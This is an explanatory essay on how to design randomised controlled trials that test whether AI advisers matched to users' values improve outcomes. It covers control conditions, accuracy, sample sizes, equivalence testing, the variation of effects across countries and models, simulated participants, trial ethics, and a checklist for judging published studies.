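All three versions receive accurate information about the participant's circumstances, such as income and family size, because an AI that got these wrong would look broken. The matched and mismatched versions also receive profiles in the same format, with the same instructions for using them, so they should sound equally personal and differ only in whose values they follow.

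The study needs the mismatched AI because attempts to personalise can affect people even when the AI has no information about them. In the first session of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the AI with memory had no earlier conversations to remember, so it differed from the non-personalised AI only in its instructions. Participants still reported being less receptive to its advice (d = −0.35).

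The study also needs the ordinary AI for comparison, as two experiments on charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) show. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among charities. Some appeals were generic, some suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with a contrasting profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, well-targeted appeals raised no more than generic ones, but badly targeted appeals raised less than well-targeted ones. In the second, with 642 people, well-targeted appeals received 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and badly targeted ones 11.0%. Without the generic appeals, both experiments would have seemed to show a benefit of personalisation, but in the first the difference arose mostly because badly targeted appeals reduced donations.

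The earlier model, in which the loss from a mismatch is the squared distance between the AI's weight and the user's, shows how much a comparison with a mismatched AI can inflate the benefit of matching. For varied users, an AI set to the average weight had an average loss of 0.04. An AI set to a random other person's weight would have an average loss of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, because both people differ from the average. The matched AI would therefore look twice as beneficial against the mismatched AI as against an ordinary AI with a good default. Comparing it with the mismatched AI tests whether fit matters at all, but a developer deciding whether to match AIs to users needs the comparison with the ordinary AI.

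Training gives even the ordinary AI some values, so the researchers should report how far its advice is from what the average participant would want.

All participants should receive the same description of the AI. In the experiment reported in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), the researchers told participants whether a writing assistant would use the passages they highlighted, because they wanted people to highlight text in order to get personalised suggestions. But this mixed the effect of personalisation with the effect of expecting it.

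### Separating alignment from accuracy

Half of the people with each version get an AI that is nearly always right about facts, and the other half get one that makes more mistakes. The mistakes come on the same questions in all three versions. This gives six groups and shows whether the effect of alignment depends on how good the advice is. In an invented example, participants set themselves spending goals, and the table gives the share of goals they meet:

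| | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Matched AI | 60% | 42% |
| Mismatched AI | 54% | 48% |
| Effect of matching | +6 points | −6 points |

Here people check the matched AI's advice less carefully, which helps them when the advice is right and hurts them when it is wrong. A trial with only the more accurate AI would show a benefit, a trial with only the less accurate AI would show harm, and averaging the two results would show no effect.

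Giving an AI a value profile could also change its factual claims. An AI told to put the environment first might overstate how much money a heat pump saves. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should ask every version the same factual questions, and supply the answers from a fixed list if the versions disagree.

### An outcome that is not an opinion of the AI

The primary outcome is the share of their own goals that participants meet. Before the trial, each person writes down five goals, such as saving a certain amount or cooking at home four evenings a week. At the end, assessors check receipts and bank statements without knowing which AI each person used. Trust and appropriate reliance are secondary outcomes.

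How people rate an AI can differ from how it affects them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence but tailored its arguments to some people's circumstances. With tailoring, 59.2% of people reconsidered their decision, compared with 35.0% without it. Seven ratings of the AI, including two of trust, showed no detectable change, though with 60 people in each of four groups, the experiment could have missed modest changes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies of charitable giving with the opposite pattern, in which an AI's emotional language or personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

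The trial should also test what people can do after they lose access to the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which AI help improved immediate results in arithmetic and reading. But people who then lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. A matched AI could similarly help someone meet their goals for a month but leave them less able to plan a budget alone.

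Goals are an imperfect standard. Some people will set easy ones, though random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups. An AI might also persuade someone, for good reasons, that a goal was foolish. Participants should therefore say at the end which of their original goals they still endorse, and the researchers should report the results with and without the goals they no longer endorse.

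### Deciding in advance what size of effect matters

Before collecting data, the researchers state the smallest effect that would matter. Here it could be d = 0.2, meaning the average user of the matched AI does better than about 58% of people with the mismatched one. Alignment has drawbacks, such as requiring users to hand over personal information, so a much smaller gain may not be worth having. Akbulut and colleagues chose d = 0.30 for their trial.

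Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 between two groups with 80% power takes about 393 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims, which raises the number to about 666 per group. It also reports that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals, which is another reason not to base the sample size on a published effect.

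Testing whether accuracy changes the effect of alignment takes even more people. Such a change is an interaction, a difference between two differences, so its estimate contains the random error of four group averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify.

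| Effect of alignment with the more accurate AI | Effect with the less accurate AI | Interaction | People needed in four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | About 790 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 3,140 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | About 12,560 |

A trial of moderate size can show whether alignment turns from helpful to harmful when the AI is less accurate, but not whether its benefit only halves.

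The trial must also be able to show that alignment makes no important difference. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result is not enough to show this. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to rule out a benefit of 0.2 or more and the other to rule out a harm of 0.2 or more. If both succeed, the two versions count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true effect is zero, about 429 people in each group give an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

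The table applies this to four invented results. It uses 95% intervals, which are slightly wider but lead to the same conclusions here.

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 | A benefit large enough to matter |
| 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | A real benefit, but too small to matter |
| 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 | No difference that matters |
| 0.02 (100 people per group) | −0.26 to 0.30 | Undecided |

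The last two estimates are the same, but only the larger trial answers the question. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* notes that results like the one in the second row are common in very large studies. A report that gave only the p-value would present such a result as a success. The researchers must publish the 0.2 threshold before they see the data, so they can't choose one that suits the result.

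### Following people for a month

Four weeks give the novelty time to fade and some advice time to have consequences. A final survey a month after participants lose access to the AI would show whether any benefit lasts. A separate group who use the AI only once, like the one in the study by Kirk and colleagues, would help distinguish the effects of repeated use from changes that would have happened anyway.

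The analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who hardly used the AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) explains why with a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned versions had no significant effects on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Comparing only the people who used each AI most would create the same uncertainty.

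The trial should recruit more people than it needs, because some will drop out. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, 1,381 people completed the intake survey, and 992 of them (72%) were included in the analysis after five days of sessions. At that rate, a trial that needs 6,000 people at the end should survey about 8,350 at the start, and a month-long trial would probably need more.

Payments to participants set a minimum cost. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, so each person who completed their trial received about $56. At the same hourly rate, twelve 15-minute sessions over four weeks and an hour of surveys would come to $80 a person, or $480,000 for 6,000 people. Recruitment fees, translation, staff and the AI itself would cost extra.

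### Why more countries can be better than more people

Suppose the 6,000 participants are divided equally among the three versions of the AI, so that 4,000 of them have either the matched or the mismatched one. The researchers could recruit these 4,000 in four countries or in 20. If the effect of alignment varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average effect across countries is

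√(0.1² / number of countries + 4 / number of people)

The first term comes from having only some of the world's countries and the second from having only some of their people.

| | 4 countries | 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the choice of countries (0.1² / countries) | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| Error from the choice of people (4 / 4,000) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Standard error (square root of the sum) | 0.059 | 0.039 |
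| 95% margin of error | ±0.12 | ±0.08 |

Recruiting more people in the same four countries can't close this gap. Even with unlimited participants, the standard error would be 0.1/√4 = 0.05, which is still larger than with 4,000 people in 20 countries. Four countries also give a very poor estimate of how much the effect varies between countries, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

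The calculation treats the countries as a random sample, but twenty countries chosen because they have good online panels would overrepresent rich and well-connected places. With only 200 people in each country for this comparison, the trial would also provide little evidence about any one country. A government that wants to know about its own citizens would learn more from a large national trial.

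### Registered reports, shared trials and live products

A registered report protects the trial from selective publication. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses, but a 96% success rate is hard to explain without selective reporting. The format delays the trial, which can't start until the review is finished.

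Reaching 20 countries requires many teams, and centralising recruitment is one way to keep their work comparable. ManyDesigns' *frequently asked questions (FAQ)* describes a project in which research teams host their own experiments while coordinators send them participants and retrieve the data. For the alignment trial, local teams would also have to translate the value survey and check that the questions mean the same thing everywhere. SICSS's *The Real Costs of Collaborative CSS*, an interview with Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, calls large collaborations of this kind "brutally expensive, slow, and hard to coordinate".

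*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), in which Budak took part, tested five ways of ranking social media posts on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, so the researchers didn't need the companies' help. The new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, but slightly worsened people's reported experiences on the platforms. They had no detectable effect on well-being. A similar extension could test alignment by adding a value profile to the chatbot a person already uses.

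Field experiments lose many potential participants. According to *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, only about 30 of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey installed and kept the extension, and completed the first questionnaire. Those who remain may be unusually patient or relaxed about privacy. The update estimates a cost of $60 to $65 per participant by adding a payment of $10 to $15 to a cost of $50 per installation. But more than half of the roughly 15,000 people who installed the extension did not become participants, so the cost per person who stayed was probably closer to $120. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), which invited researchers to submit algorithms, gave an expected cost of about $50,000 per algorithm.

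A company can do this more cheaply with its own product. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a four-week experiment at Alibaba in early 2024 with 5,940 new customer service agents, who handled about 2.56 million chats. The company gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group of the agents, and to the rest the day after the test ended. Since companies often release features in stages, randomising who gets them first adds little cost. But a company chooses what to measure and publish, and one that sells an aligned AI has an interest in finding that alignment works.

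*Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains that trials give the most control, while field studies show more natural behaviour. It would be sensible to run a trial of the full design first, then a simpler field experiment that compares only the matched and ordinary AI.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

Developers release new models faster than researchers can finish trials. Alibaba's experiment ended in February 2024, but the paper reporting it, *Generative AI in Action*, appeared two years later. Models can also change during a study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. One described a publicly available model that began refusing more requests while the team was still designing its experiment.

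The researchers can prevent this by using one version of the model throughout the study. This is easy if the model's weights are openly available, because the researchers can run their own copy. Kirk and colleagues did so for their month-long trial, after confirming with 297 people that their changes to the model worked as intended. A fixed model keeps the comparison fair, but few people may still be using it by the time the results appear. Updating the model for all groups at once also keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes a changing system.

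The formula for countries also applies to models. If the effect of alignment varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, a one-model trial's estimate for AI in general has a standard error of at least 0.1, however many people and countries the trial includes. Randomly assigning participants to four different models would reduce the standard error to about 0.063. The researchers could then repeat a smaller version of the trial with each new generation of models to see whether the effect is changing.

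No design can guarantee that a result will hold for future AI, but some results should stay valid longer than others. How much people value a good match depends largely on people, while an AI's ability to infer someone's values depends on the model and may improve quickly. Reporting these two findings separately would let later researchers update only the one that has changed.

### Whether language models can replace the participants

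Simulated participants would solve the problems of speed and cost. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person and asks how that person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, some of which is impressive. In one project, models built from interviews with 1,000 people predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In another, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects.

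However, the same models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both figures applied to one model, a significant simulated result would be about equally likely whether or not people had shown the effect, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from it. Some of the human studies may have missed real effects, but most probably did not. Models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes.

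Simulating users is particularly risky in studies of alignment. Language models have learned from text in which people, including researchers, say that similarity increases trust. A simulated user may therefore trust a like-minded AI because the model is repeating that pattern, even if real users would respond differently.

Simulations of long-term use can suggest hypotheses for human studies. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), simulated students who could consult an affirming AI for 50 days ended with less stress than those without AI (0.34 against 0.49) but far more dependence on AI (0.55 against 0.12). Whether an AI might relieve stress while creating dependence is worth testing. But these figures come from a single simulated class and follow from how the researchers built the students, so they are not evidence about real students.

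Hullman and colleagues favour a middle course they call statistical calibration. Researchers study some real people, simulate those same people and many others, and use the real answers to correct the simulated ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model predicts an effect of 0.42 in a large simulated sample. For the people who were also studied directly, it predicts 0.40, but the real effect is 0.15. The model overestimates the effect in that group by 0.25, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 0.42 − 0.25 = 0.17.

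The correction removes the model's bias if the real participants represent the wider group. At best, it reduces the number of real participants needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between each person's predicted and actual outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 by only 9%. For now, simulated participants are most useful for finding confusing instructions and choosing between designs before the trial begins.

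### The ethics of assigning people to a misaligned AI

The trial assigns some people an AI that follows a stranger's values. Medical researchers accept this kind of assignment when experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Equipoise exists here because nobody has shown that alignment makes users better off. Many people already use AI systems that reflect other people's values more than their own.

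The same argument doesn't justify the less accurate AI, because everyone knows that wrong information is worse. The researchers can avoid making anyone's advice worse than usual by using an ordinary AI's real mistakes on the same questions and correcting them for half of the participants. But a good ordinary AI makes few mistakes, so the groups would differ less and the trial would have less statistical power. Whatever the error rate, the trial should exclude decisions that could do lasting damage, such as those about debt or medical costs, and limit the size of purchases.

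Researchers should tell participants before they join that they may get an AI that makes mistakes or follows priorities other than their own. This warning could make participants more careful than ordinary users, but every group receives it. An independent board should review the results during the trial and be able to stop it if one group is losing money or becoming distressed.

Pilot studies can catch some harms early. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their AI sometimes intensified the emotional content of conversations about relationships, and changed its instructions. At the end of the main trial, they told all participants, including those who had left early, which version of the AI they had used and offered to delete their data.

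The mismatched AI creates a further privacy problem, because it uses one participant's values to advise another. The profile should contain only scores, never anything the person wrote. Participants also need to know that if they withdraw, the researchers can delete their profile but can't undo advice already based on it.

### A checklist for judging a published study

A good first test is to try to state the result in one sentence that names the people, the task, the two AIs, the outcome, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and the period. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers such a template and treats claims that don't fit it as probable overstatements. For Bhat and colleagues' second experiment, the sentence could be "Among 24 Michigan students playing a search game, an AI that adapted to their priorities changed team performance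 over one mission by about 6 points (95% interval −2 to 13) compared with one that weighted health and time equally."

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What exactly differed between the AIs? | You can't describe it without the word "aligned" |
| Who decided which AI was the similar one? | Participants did, by rating it |
| Did the researchers assign alignment at random? | It depended on what participants chose or answered |
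| What was the aligned AI compared with? | An AI that would suit almost nobody, or no AI at all |
| Were the AIs equally accurate? | The aligned one also gave better advice |
| When did the researchers measure values? | During or after contact with the AI |
| Does the main outcome go beyond opinions of the AI? | The study reports only trust, liking or willingness to delegate |
| Did people follow the AI more when it was right, or always? | The study reports only total reliance |
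| Could participants lose anything, or refuse the AI? | They imagined the situation or had to pick an AI |
| How many people, situations and countries were there? | Many people judged one or two scenarios in one country |
| If there was no significant difference, what does the interval rule out? | It still includes a large benefit or harm |
| Did the researchers publish their plan beforehand? | They chose the outcome or scoring method after seeing the data |
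| How long did people use the AI? | One session, for a claim about lasting benefit |
| Which model and version did they use? | The study doesn't say, or the model changed midway |
| Has an independent team found the same result? | The only support comes from the same team or the same participants |
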